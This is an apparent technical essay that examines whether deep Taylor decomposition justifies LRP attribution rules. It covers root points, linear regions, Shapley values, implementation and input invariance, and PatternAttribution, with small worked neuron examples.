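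This refutes the stated reason, because the constraint guarantees a root but not one that standard Taylor decomposition can use. However, the counterexample works only with negative biases, since the expansion near the origin is exact in a network without biases.

The propagation rules require the constraint only to ensure that each search segment reaches the neuron's boundary. The expansion is at that boundary, with the slopes of the active side, not at the far end of the segment. At a point 99 per cent of the way from the input to neuron A's root, the neuron outputs 0.03 and still has slopes of (2, −1, 1). An expansion around that point distributes 2.97 of the 3 units, and the rule is the limit of such expansions as the point approaches the root. The counterexample therefore does not invalidate the derivation for a single neuron. Montavon and colleagues had already placed the root on the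 active side six years before the objection.

The reference point in the 2019 derivation of LRP-0 is not a valid place to expand the function, because it is at or next to the origin, where a neuron with a negative bias is off.

### Expanding layer by layer

Sixt and Landgraf state in Proposition 1 that the admissible root points for a layer's relevance function all lie in the linear region of the network above that layer. Expanding recursively cannot enlarge this region, which counts against the hope that valid roots become easier to find when many small expansions replace one large one.

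The proof works down from the output. At the top, the relevance is the output being explained, so the relevance function and the output function have the same regions. One layer down, the relevance function passes its inputs through that layer's ReLUs and then through the relevance function above. A root point is valid only if it stays on the same side of every boundary in its own layer and the activations it produces are valid for the function above. Each step down can add boundaries but cannot remove them.

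The argument holds if one treats all the relevances in a layer as a single function, but deep Taylor decomposition expands them one at a time. In the one-layer network, neuron A's relevance depends only on A, so its linear region is the whole half of the input space where A is active. The z-rule's root for A is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the same point that failed as a root for the whole network. Neuron B is off there, so the point lies outside the network's linear region, but the expansion of A is still exact because it does not involve B. B has its own root at (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the two expansions together account for the full output of 4.

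Splitting the problem therefore creates room for valid root points in a one-layer network, but much less in deeper networks. Under gradient × input, for example, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times the slope of the network's output with respect to that activation. Its neighbours in the same layer can switch off without changing that slope only if no neuron in a higher layer switches as a result, and in densely connected layers every higher neuron receives input from those neighbours.

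For the z⁺-rule, even a root inside the region may not be good enough. Suppose an output neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃). The z⁺-rule gives the first input the relevance

R₁ = x₁ · (x₁ + x₂ − x₃) / (x₁ + x₂)

With x₂ and x₃ both held at 1, this simplifies to x₁² / (x₁ + 1). It equals 0.5 at x₁ = 1, 1.33 at x₁ = 2 and 2.25 at x₁ = 3, so it is nonlinear in x₁, even though the output neuron stays active and the network is linear throughout. The curve is flat at the root, x₁ = 0, so an expansion of the true relevance around that point would assign nothing, even though the path to it never leaves the linear region. The linear-region condition guarantees an exact expansion of the network, but not of relevances that a rule like this one has already redistributed.

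### How often do the roots leave the region?

Sixt and Landgraf also tested the root points numerically. Their untrained network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten units each, with random weights and, as the theory requires, zero or negative biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1. For LRP-0, the γ-rule with γ = 1, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

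If every root lay in the input's region, the gradients would match in 100 per cent of cases, but none of the four rules reached that figure. With γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.70 per cent of the roots. The share of roots inside the region may be even lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient.

The result shows that the method can place root points outside the network's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf used a single untrained network because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They add that the problem would be worse in deeper networks, which can have far more regions.

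A test with random weights gives little evidence of how much harm this does, because training changes where the boundaries lie relative to the data, and real images occupy a small part of the input space. The test also counts every mismatch equally. In a network with millions of neurons, almost any movement will switch at least one of them, so the match rate could fall close to zero while the gradients barely change. The size of the residual would be more informative than the percentage of matches.

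The comparison also uses the gradient of the whole network. By that standard, the z-rule's root for neuron A would fail, even though the expansion at that root is exact.

The paper's pseudocode also differs from the derivation. To find a neuron's root point, it moves along the search direction until the pre-activation has fallen by the amount of the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation requires the pre-activation to fall to zero. The two agree only when relevance equals activation, as it does at the top of the network. Further down, for a neuron with an activation of 3, the search would stop at a pre-activation of 1.5 if the relevance were 1.5, and at −3 if it were 6. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the points it tested were not the theory's root points.

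Sixt and Landgraf checked their implementation against the widely used software library Captum and found differences below 10⁻⁸. But that check would not reveal the discrepancy, because both versions give the same shares. The theory takes the correct step and multiplies it by the slope of the relevance, which is the neuron's slope times a constant. The pseudocode scales the step by that same constant and then multiplies it by the neuron's slope alone.

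The experiment also compared network outputs. With γ = 1, 13.85 per cent of the roots produced exactly the same output as the original input, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that at least these roots cannot explain the output. Some of these cases may be harmless. If a neuron has no relevance, the pseudocode takes a step of length zero, so the root coincides with the input and the neuron passes on no relevance. Such cases would also count as matching gradients, so the 38.70 per cent would include them.

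### Can a root leave the non-negative domain?

A root can also be invalid because no layer could produce it. In a footnote, Sixt and Landgraf say that the γ-rule can lead to negative root points, although it is meant for layers whose inputs are never negative. Their example is γ = 0, where the rule becomes the z-rule and they write the root as

x̃ = x · (1 − Rⱼ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ)

This is negative if the relevance Rⱼ is larger than the sum of the contributions. The formula, like the pseudocode, uses the relevance where the derivation uses the pre-activation. Neuron A's contributions add up to 4. If the layers above give it a relevance of 6 instead of 3, the formula puts the root at (−1, −0.5, −0.5). In the training-free model, however, the extra factor of 2 cancels, and the root stays at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

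With the pre-activation in place of the relevance, the γ = 0 root is x · (−bⱼ) / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ. For a neuron with a zero or negative bias this is never negative. The same holds for every other γ. Write P for the sum of the neuron's positive contributions and N for the size of its negative ones. When the search runs towards lower activity, the root stays in the domain as long as

bⱼ ≤ γN / (1 + γ) and bⱼ ≤ γP

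Both conditions hold if the bias is zero or negative. Neuron A has P = 5 and N = 1, so with γ = 1 the root stays in the domain as long as the bias is at most 0.5. The root is (0, 0.5, 0) when the bias is 0.5, and its first coordinate falls to −0.22 when the bias is 1.

So the footnote's conclusion is right for networks with positive biases, such as large image classifiers, but wrong for the networks in the original derivation. A larger γ helps keep the root inside the domain, but if a neuron has no inhibitory contributions (N = 0), any positive bias puts the root outside it.

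### Why smooth activations do not help

Sixt and Landgraf consider replacing the ReLU with a smooth function but reject the idea. The usual choice is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. A smooth network has no linear regions, so no boundary would restrict the choice of root. However, a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms, and the recursion creates a new problem, described in their Proposition 4.

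The relevances in one layer already contain the slopes of the relevance function above. Expanding them requires differentiating them again, and by the product rule the result includes a second derivative. The next layer down differentiates once more, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf write that it is unclear how these chains behave. In softplus, making the corner 10 times sharper, and so closer to a ReLU, multiplies the second derivative at zero by 10 and the fourth by 1,000.

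Softplus is also always positive, so a softplus neuron has no root at all. Montavon and colleagues mention a shifted version in a note on standard Taylor decomposition:

(1/t) · log(0.5 + 0.5eᵗᶻ)

This function is zero at z = 0 and approaches the ReLU as t grows. But its slope at the root is 1/2 for every t, halfway between the slopes of 0 and 1 on either side of the rounded corner. For a pre-activation of 3 and t = 10, the function's value is 2.93 while the first-order term is 1.5. Nearly half of the relevance goes into the residual, and increasing t does not recover it. Higher-order terms cannot either, because the Taylor series around this root converges only up to a distance of π/t, or about 0.31 here. The one-sided slope that the ReLU derivation uses is a better choice than the smoothed function's slope.

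Proposition 4 contrasts smooth networks with ReLU networks, in which the higher-order terms are supposed to vanish. They do if the root points are fixed, because the relevances are then linear within each region. But with the z⁺-rule the relevances are curved, as in the example x₁² / (x₁ + 1), so higher-order derivatives accumulate in ReLU networks too. In practice nobody computes these derivatives, because the rules for ReLU layers and for the smooth gates of LSTMs treat everything from the layers above as a constant factor, whose derivative is zero.

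### The defence by relevance model

That constant factor also supports the best reply to the whole objection. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the training-free relevance model, a single ReLU neuron times a constant, rather than the network or the exact relevance function that Proposition 1 describes. This model has two linear pieces and one boundary, however deep the network is. Every search segment ends at that boundary without crossing it, so the expansion is exact. Other neurons may switch on or off along the segment, but they are not part of the model. The same is true of each unit in the trained min-max model, as long as its bias stays fixed. On this view, a test that compares network gradients examines a different function from the one the method expands.

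The z-, z⁺- and γ-rules also support the reply, because under them a hidden neuron's true relevance is its activation times some factor, even if that factor varies. When the activation is zero, so is the relevance, provided the factor remains finite. The model's root is therefore normally a root of the true relevance function too, and only the slopes can be wrong.

But an exact expansion of the relevance model is only as accurate as the model itself, which treats as constant a factor that may vary. If the factor were constant within each linear region, as Sixt and Landgraf consider possible, their experiment would indirectly test the relevance model. However, this test can produce both false positives and false negatives. For example, neuron A's z-rule root lies outside the network's linear region, even though its factor is exactly 1 everywhere in the one-layer network.

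The opposite case is the small two-layer network in which the second input cancels out. For the input (1, 1), the z⁺-rule's root in the lower layer is (0, 0), and because the network has no biases, the whole path to the root stays inside the input's linear region. The root would therefore pass the linear-region test, even though the rule gives a third of the relevance to the second input, which has no influence on the output.

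A later paper, *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024), nevertheless starts from the finding that roots can lie beyond the range where the network is locally linear, and tries to fix this by optimising the choice of root. In the summary of a dissertation on interpretability, Sixt (2024) does not mention the linear regions and instead criticises the theory because it either reduces to gradient × input or is under-constrained, depending on how the roots vary with the input.

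## Does the theory single out one explanation?

Having a valid root point is weak support for a rule if rival rules have valid root points too. At a single neuron, every possible division of the relevance has a root. Suppose someone wants input i to receive the share rᵢ, where the shares can be any numbers that add up to the neuron's relevance Rⱼ. If none of the weights is zero, they can choose the search direction

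vᵢ = rᵢ / wᵢⱼ

In the general formula, each product vᵢwᵢⱼ then equals rᵢ and the denominator equals Rⱼ, so input i receives exactly rᵢ.

Neuron A has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (2, −1, 1), a bias of −1 and an output of 3. Its second input inhibits it, but a Taylor expansion can still assign all the relevance to that input. The shares are then (0, 3, 0), the search direction is (0, −3, 0) and the root is (2, 4, 1), where the pre-activation is 4 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 0. The expansion is exact, and the shares are non-negative and add up to 3. The root's coordinates are also non-negative, so a layer of ReLU neurons could produce it.

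The same method works for the whole one-layer network. Neuron B, max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1), outputs 1 and has a root at (2, 0, 1). Expanding around that root assigns all of B's relevance to the second input, so the network's relevance map is (0, 4, 0). Yet near the point being explained, changing the second input does not change the network's output, because raising it lowers A by as much as it raises B.

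### What the stated conditions exclude

The non-negative domain does exclude some divisions. An exciting input cannot fall below zero, so its share cannot exceed its contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ. For neuron A, the third input can receive at most 1. Shares of (0, 0, 3) are impossible because their root, (2, 1, −2), has a negative third input. An inhibiting input receives positive relevance when it is higher at the root, and ReLU activations have no upper limit, so its share has no upper limit either. If the inputs were instead pixels bounded between −1 and 3, the second input could receive at most 2, but shares of (1, 2, 0) would still be allowed.

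One could object that the root (2, 4, 1) adds activity, whereas Montavon and colleagues wanted a root point to "selectively remove information" from the image. If the search may only lower inputs, this restriction and positivity together fix the inhibiting input's share at zero, as in the z⁺-rule. The two conditions still allow every division of neuron A's relevance between (2, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0). The z⁺-rule's (2.4, 0, 0.6) comes from lowering both exciting inputs by the same percentage, which neither condition requires.

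Nearness would exclude the root (2, 4, 1), which is 3 units away from the input. But it doesn't select the z⁺-rule, since the w²-rule's root is nearer and also admissible. Nor does it select the w²-rule unless one has already decided how to measure distance. The 2015 paper asks only for a root in the vicinity of the input "under some distance metric", and for neuron A three common measures lead to three different explanations:

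| Distance measured by | Nearest root | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| sum of the changes to all inputs | (0.5, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| largest change to any one input | (1.25, 1.75, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) |

Combining the two ideas comes closer. If the search may only lower inputs and the map must be positive, the root nearest to neuron A's input by straight-line distance is the z⁺ root, but only because the exciting inputs happen to be in the same ratio as their weights. For the input (2, 1, 0.2), the nearest such root is (1, 1, 0), which gives shares of (2, 0, 0.2), while the z⁺-rule gives about (2.10, 0, 0.10).

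Montavon and colleagues credit the derived rules with a "unique solution" in their comparison tables. This is correct for each rule individually, because it returns one map, whereas an iterative search for a root can end in different places. But it doesn't mean that the theory leads to only one rule. They also call the root point the "one free variable" of Taylor decomposition, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that the input domain does not determine a unique root. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "no principled way to pick the roots and rules exists".

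### Roots that stay fixed

Over several layers, it also matters whether a root moves when the input does. Sixt and Landgraf call a root locally constant if it stays where it is under small changes to the layer's input. Their Proposition 2 states that if all the roots are locally constant, the relevances of the inputs are

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the relevance at x̃ is zero, only the second term remains. With x̃ at the origin, that term is gradient × input.

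A hidden neuron's relevance is a slope times the distance between its activation and the root. If the root stays fixed as the activation changes, raising the activation by one unit changes the relevance by that slope, so the relevance function has the same slopes as the network. The expansion one layer down uses those slopes, and the same holds for each layer down to the pixels, so the roots chosen in the upper layers don't affect the pixels' relevance.

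The small two-layer network from earlier illustrates this. Its hidden activations are x₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ and x₂ = u₂, and its output is x₁ − x₂. At u = (1, 1), the fixed root (0, 0) gives the hidden neurons relevances of 3 and −1, while the fixed root (1, 1) gives them 2 and 0. In both cases, expanding the lower layer around the origin gives the inputs relevances of 2 and 0, the same as gradient × input.

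Proposition 2 generalises the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input that Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016. Their proof also covers max-pooling when the largest input receives all the relevance. With the ε-rule, the equivalence becomes exact only as ε approaches zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) relied on this result to use gradient × input in its experiments instead of LRP, which then had no known GPU implementation. The paper also notes that gradient × input fails when a function saturates. An input whose effect has levelled off has a gradient of zero and so receives no relevance, however much it contributed before that point.

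Sixt and Landgraf argue that a fixed root for each linear region would be valid and even desirable, since one would have to search for it only once per region. The root could be, for example, the point in the region with the lowest output. But the root and the resulting relevance map could then change abruptly at the boundary between two regions, which would make deep Taylor decomposition no more stable than the gradient it was meant to improve on.

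However, the formula in Proposition 2 contains a single x̃, while deep Taylor decomposition allows each neuron its own root. If these separate roots are fixed, the result is gradient × input minus a constant for each input. The constants depend on the roots and can be large. For example, the roots (2, 4, 1) for neuron A and (2, 0, 1) for neuron B can stay fixed as the input changes, and they give the map (0, 4, 0), whereas gradient × input gives (4, 0, 2). The reduction to gradient × input therefore holds when all the neurons in a layer share a reference point, as they do in the 2019 derivation of LRP-0, which uses the origin.

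Most of the derived rules use roots that change with the input. For example, if neuron A's second input falls from 1 to 0, its z⁺ root shifts from (0.8, 1, 0.4) to (0.4, 0, 0.2).

### Roots that move with the input

Proposition 3 covers moving roots. For one hidden neuron with activation a, slope w and root ã(a), the relevance is w · (a − ã(a)), and its derivative is

w · (1 − ã′(a))

where ã′ is the rate at which the root moves as the activation changes. At a rate of 0 the derivative is w, as in Proposition 2. At a rate of 0.5 it is half of w, at 1 it vanishes, and at 2 it changes sign. The layer below expands this function, so the movement of a root in one layer can weaken, cancel or reverse the relevance that reaches the next. In a full layer, a neuron's root can also move when its neighbours' activations change, and the single rate becomes a table of derivatives called a Jacobian.

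Sixt and Landgraf observe that nothing in the theory restricts this Jacobian. They infer that "any explanation could be justified" and that a theory with this property is insufficient. But the formula proves only that the movement of the roots affects the result, not that every movement is compatible with the other conditions, such as conservation. If the relevances in a layer always add up to the output, their derivatives must add up to the output's derivatives. Moving the roots can then change how the derivatives are divided among the neurons, but not their total.

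The rules that people use also omit the Jacobian, because they treat the factor from the layers above as constant. For these rules, the freedom comes from the choice of search direction at each neuron, as in the proof that opened this section.

If the root points can be chosen freely, the theory allows almost any relevance map with the right total. For example, if every first-layer neuron has a non-zero weight for every pixel and the pixels can take any value, root points can be chosen so that each neuron divides its relevance among the pixels in the same proportions as the desired map. In a convolutional network, however, each first-layer neuron receives only a small patch of the image, so a pixel can receive relevance only from neurons whose patches contain it.

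The search conventions of Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by excluding the α2β1 and flat rules. But they would still allow a hidden-layer rule that finds the root by enlarging all active inhibiting inputs by the same factor until the neuron's output reaches zero. If no inhibiting input is active, this rule uses the z⁺-rule. For neuron A, it gives the root (2, 4, 1) and assigns all the relevance to the inhibiting input. It is conservative and positive, and it has an admissible root for every non-negative input. Each relevance is also an activation times a non-negative factor, which is the form the next expansion needs.

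This recipe is open to the objection that its factor is far from constant. As neuron A's second input shrinks towards zero, that input still receives all of the neuron's relevance, but at zero it abruptly receives none. The theory requires the factor to be approximately constant, but doesn't limit how much it may vary, and the z⁺-rule's factor varies too. "Any explanation" is therefore an overstatement once the search conventions are in place, though they still allow explanations that nobody would want.

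### Shapley values and their axioms

Sixt and Landgraf give the Shapley value as an example of a better-founded method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the theorem behind it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A cooperative game is a function v(S) that gives the payoff when only the players in the group S take part, with no payoff for an empty group. In 1953 Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the full payoff satisfies four axioms in every such game. The shares must add up to the full payoff (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount must receive the same share (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must receive nothing (dummy). If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share must be the same weighted sum of that player's shares in those two games (linearity).

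The proof of uniqueness uses games in which a group T earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside T get nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency, the members of T split the payoff equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its shares. Each player's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive.

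Applying this to a neuron requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. If absent inputs are set to zero, averaging over the six possible orders gives Shapley values of (3, −0.5, 0.5) for neuron A's inputs. If they take their values from (0, 1, 0), the far end of the z⁺-rule's search segment, the Shapley values are (2.5, 0, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey call this decision "often the most consequential modelling choice" and cite earlier work that found at least four distinct Shapley values for explaining models.

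The axioms thus determine how to divide the difference in output between an input and a reference point, but not which reference point to use. One can even choose a root. If a neuron's deep Taylor shares are all non-negative, they are also its Shapley values relative to the root. Starting from the root, changing input i to its actual value raises the pre-activation by rᵢ. Because no rᵢ is negative, the pre-activation never falls below zero, so input i adds exactly rᵢ to the output regardless of the order in which the inputs are changed. The shares (0, 3, 0) satisfy all four axioms relative to the root (2, 4, 1), and the z⁺ shares satisfy them relative to their own root.

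The contrast is greater for a whole network, where deep Taylor decomposition needs a root for every neuron in every layer. A user of Shapley values chooses only one definition of absence, in terms of the inputs, and the axioms determine the rest. The axioms also exclude some maps that deep Taylor decomposition accepts. In the two-layer network whose output is 2u₁, the z⁺-rule gives a third of the relevance to u₂, but the dummy axiom requires u₂ to receive none. However, exact Shapley values for d inputs require 2ᵈ evaluations of v. According to Sarpong and Commey, that is generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs, while deep Taylor decomposition needs a single backward pass.

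Another kind of game yields LRP rules directly. *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) recasts the backward pass as a two-player game on an extended version of the network's graph. Gradients and the whole αβ family of rules correspond to particular equilibria of this game. The family includes α2β1, for which deep Taylor decomposition has no general derivation. A rule can therefore have a derivation in one framework but not in another. The game also leaves a choice open, because different equilibria produce different rules.

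### One function, several networks

Even with a fixed rule, the explanation depends on how the network divides its computation into layers. One can replace neuron A with two neurons in sequence:

u = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), followed by max(0, u + x₃ − 1)

The output is the same wherever 2x₁ ≥ x₂. At (2, 1, 1), u and the output are both 3. The z⁺-rule divides the output's relevance in the ratio 3 to 1, so u receives 2.25 and x₃ receives 0.75. It then passes all of u's relevance to x₁. The shares are (2.25, 0, 0.75) instead of (2.4, 0, 0.6). The inhibition reduces the relevance of both exciting inputs by the same percentage in the single neuron, but in the sequence it reduces only the contribution that comes through u.

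The w²-rule is more sensitive, giving shares of (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) instead of (2, 0.5, 0.5). The z-rule gives (3, −0.75, 0.75) either way, but its shares change to about (2.67, −0.67, 1) if the bias of −1 moves from the second neuron to the first. Gradient × input is (4, −1, 1) in all three versions.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made this into a requirement called implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical explanations. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one divides a computation into steps. LRP, the paper argues, replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes, and combining these layer by layer does not have the same guarantee. (Neuron A and its replacement differ where 2x₁ < x₂, so they do not meet the strict definition of equivalence, although they agree all around the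 input in question.)

With the z⁺-rule, rewriting a network without changing its output can move nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that are disconnected from the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a general way to do this by adding two neurons whose contributions to the next layer cancel. Suppose the real signal comes from a neuron with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. If the two new neurons both have an activation of 100 and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the output is still 1. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative weight, so it assigns 100/101 of the relevance, about 99 per cent, to the new neuron with the positive weight, even though the other new neuron cancels its contribution.

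This map has a root where the signal falls to 0.99, the first new neuron falls to 99.01, and the second stays at 100. The root satisfies the domain condition because all three values are non-negative, but no image could produce it because the two new neurons are always equal. Requiring activations to be non-negative is therefore much weaker than requiring that some image could produce them.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) accepts that rule-based methods lack implementation invariance and proposes rewriting each network in a standard form before explaining it. This works well for consecutive linear operations, such as a convolution followed by batch normalisation. However, it would not turn the sequence with u back into neuron A, because a ReLU separates the two steps. The standard form is also an additional convention that does not come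 from the Taylor expansion.

Deep Taylor decomposition deliberately uses a network's structure to make the expansions easy. Someone who wants to know how the network reaches its output might welcome an explanation that depends on that structure. This defence is reasonable for the sequence with u, which combines the inputs in a different order. It is much less convincing for a pair of neurons that cancel each other, or for the order in which a computer multiplies three numbers.

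That order matters in the rules for attention. *AttnLRP* divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that this rule is not implementation invariant. Their example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the last factor receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each, which gives (6, 6, 12). If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the result is (12, 6, 6). The output and its gradients are the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24. (A single expansion of the triple product around the actual values would give all three factors the same first-order term, and therefore 8 each.)

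The example also applies to linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. It multiplies three matrices, the queries, keys and values, and can start with either the queries and keys or the keys and values. To compare the two orders, You and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The two sets of relevances were not fully correlated, and they differed in how well they matched the effect of removing each input. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so their order cannot be changed. For standard attention, You and colleagues conclude only that the rule may also violate invariance.

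## Can data or another principle fix the root point?

Five years before Sixt and Landgraf concluded that no principled choice of root exists, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They had also noticed that infinitely many rules fit deep Taylor decomposition, and they addressed this with PatternAttribution, a method that learns each neuron's root point from data.

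### Learning the root from data

Their argument starts with a single linear neuron that has two inputs. Each input vector is the sum of a signal, which carries the quantity y that the neuron should output, and a distractor, which carries only random noise ε:

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second input from the first cancels the noise and leaves y. For example, if y = 1 and ε = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1.

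One can't find the signal from the weights alone, and has to learn it from data. If the distractor's direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the best weights change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). But if the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal's direction changes from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the best weights remain (1, −1).

Kindermans and colleagues interpret a root point as an estimate of the distractor. The difference between input and root is then an estimate of the signal. For the input (3, 2), the rules imply these estimates:

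| Rule | Root (distractor) | Estimated signal | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| w² | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The z-rule treats the whole input as signal. The distractor's contributions of 2 and −2 cancel in the output but remain in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of z-rule heatmaps to such contributions. The w²-rule assumes that the signal points in the direction of the weights, which would be correct if the noise had no structure for the weights to cancel.

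To choose between estimates, they look at the residual, the part of the input that an estimate leaves out. A good estimate leaves a residual from which no linear function can predict the output. The w²-rule fails this test because both coordinates of its residual are ε + y/2, which still depends on y. If the signal estimate is the output times a fixed direction a, which they call a pattern, the condition has one solution:

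a = cov(x, y) / Σᵢ wᵢ cov(xᵢ, y)

In the example, only the first input varies with y, so the pattern is (1, 0). The propagation rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼRⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the entry for input i in neuron j's pattern. As *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes it, the method searches for each neuron's root in the direction of its pattern, so this is the general formula with v = a. The products wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ add up to one for each neuron, so the rule conserves relevance. They don't depend on the current input, which affects the map only through the neurons' activations, as with the w²-rule. Biases receive no relevance because a constant does not vary with the output.

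Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by measuring, for every neuron, how much of the information in its input a direction captures. The learned directions captured more than the weights did, which suggests that much of the weight in trained neurons serves to cancel distractors. A test that degraded the images and a visual comparison of the maps gave results consistent with this. The neuron-by-neuron result is weaker evidence for the new rule, because the rule's patterns are derived by optimizing the same criterion that the test measures.

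The criterion also leaves more open than it seems to. An estimate that treats the whole input as signal has a residual of zero, which cannot vary with the output, so the z-rule satisfies the covariance condition trivially. What excludes it is the additional decision to use a fixed direction for each neuron. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the condition has several solutions, and they offer two. The formula above is for linear neurons. For ReLU neurons they replace the covariance with

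E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y]

where y is the pre-activation and E₊ is an average over only those inputs that activate the neuron. (Inputs that leave it off have a pattern of their own.)

The two solutions can differ on whether an input supports the output. Suppose a neuron with weights (1, −1) receives four equally common input vectors, (2, 1), (4, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The linear formula gives the pattern (0.67, −0.33), and the ReLU formula gives (1.4, 0.4). For the vector (4, 1), where the output is 3, the shares are (2, 1) under the linear formula and (4.2, −1.2) under the ReLU formula, so the second input's share changes sign. The criterion also doesn't keep the root inside the input domain. Here the ReLU formula's root is (−0.2, −0.2), which no ReLU layer could produce.

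Learning from data also changes what the map explains. In the original example, the second input receives no relevance, although raising it by 1 would lower the output by 1. If the data had a signal in the direction (2, 1), the relevances would be 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, even with the same weights. PatternAttribution shows where the detected quantity appears in the data. That is reasonable to want to know, but the answer depends on the data as well as the network.

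### Adding a constant to every input

Another approach is to require that an explanation not depend on changes that make no difference to the network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed this requirement, called input invariance, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. If we add a constant mᵢ to each input i and subtract Σᵢ wᵢⱼmᵢ from the bias of each first-layer neuron j, the two changes cancel, so every activation, output and gradient stays the same. Only the coding of the input has changed, as when we convert a temperature from Celsius to kelvin, so the relevance map should stay the same too.

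One experiment used a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adjusting the first-layer biases produced a second network that took pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. Gradient × input and deep Taylor decomposition with a root at zero gave different maps for the two networks. PatternAttribution gave identical maps, because adding a constant does not change a covariance.

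The result can also depend on which constant one adds. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input image, passed this test with a black reference image because the value for black shifts with all the others. It failed when the added constant was a picture of a chequerboard, because the value for black then differs across the image. The chequerboard appeared in the maps of every attribution method in the comparison except PatternAttribution. Kindermans and colleagues also constructed a shift from a hand-drawn cat so that gradient × input would produce a map they had designed for a particular digit. They describe the reference point as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user must choose.

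Neuron A, with weights (2, −1, 1), shows how the test applies to the rules Montavon and colleagues derived. Adding 1 to each input changes the inputs from (2, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 2), and changing the bias from −1 to −3 keeps the output at 3.

| Rule | Shares before the shift | Shares after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (4, −1, 1) | (6, −2, 2) |
| z | (3, −0.75, 0.75) | (3, −1, 1) |
| z⁺ | (2.4, 0, 0.6) | (2.25, 0, 0.75) |
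| w² | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| zᴮ, with bounds shifted from −1 and 3 to 0 and 4 | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6) | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6) |

The w²- and zᴮ-rules, which the 2015 paper derives for the first layer, both pass. The zᴮ-rule would also pass the chequerboard test if each pixel had its own bounds. The test therefore counts against applying the z-rule to pixels, as the experiment did, but not against deep Taylor decomposition as the 2015 paper recommends it. The z⁺-rule's failure matters less because the rule is meant for hidden layers, where zero always means that the neuron below is inactive.

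Input invariance is a weak criterion for choosing a root because it only requires the root to shift along with the input. The root (2, 4, 1) meets this requirement by moving to (3, 5, 2), even though it assigns all of neuron A's relevance to the input that inhibits it. The criterion excludes rules that treat an arbitrary zero as meaningful, but any root defined relative to the data satisfies it.

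### A fair split of the Taylor terms

Deep Taylor decomposition keeps only the first-order terms of an expansion. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) keep terms of all orders and ask which inputs each term should be attributed to. They expand a function around a baseline and group the terms by the inputs they contain. Terms with one input add up to that input's independent effect, and terms with the same several inputs add up to that group's interaction effect. They show that fourteen attribution methods, including several LRP rules, compute weighted sums of these effects, with weights that differ between methods.

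Their example is a classifier that recognises a study by the objects in it:

f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. Shapley values divide the interaction equally, so the book receives 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, gives the whole interaction to every object, so the scores are 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

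Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair split:

- Low approximation error: the terms that a method uses should account for nearly all of the output.
- No unrelated allocation: an effect should go only to the inputs that take part in it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

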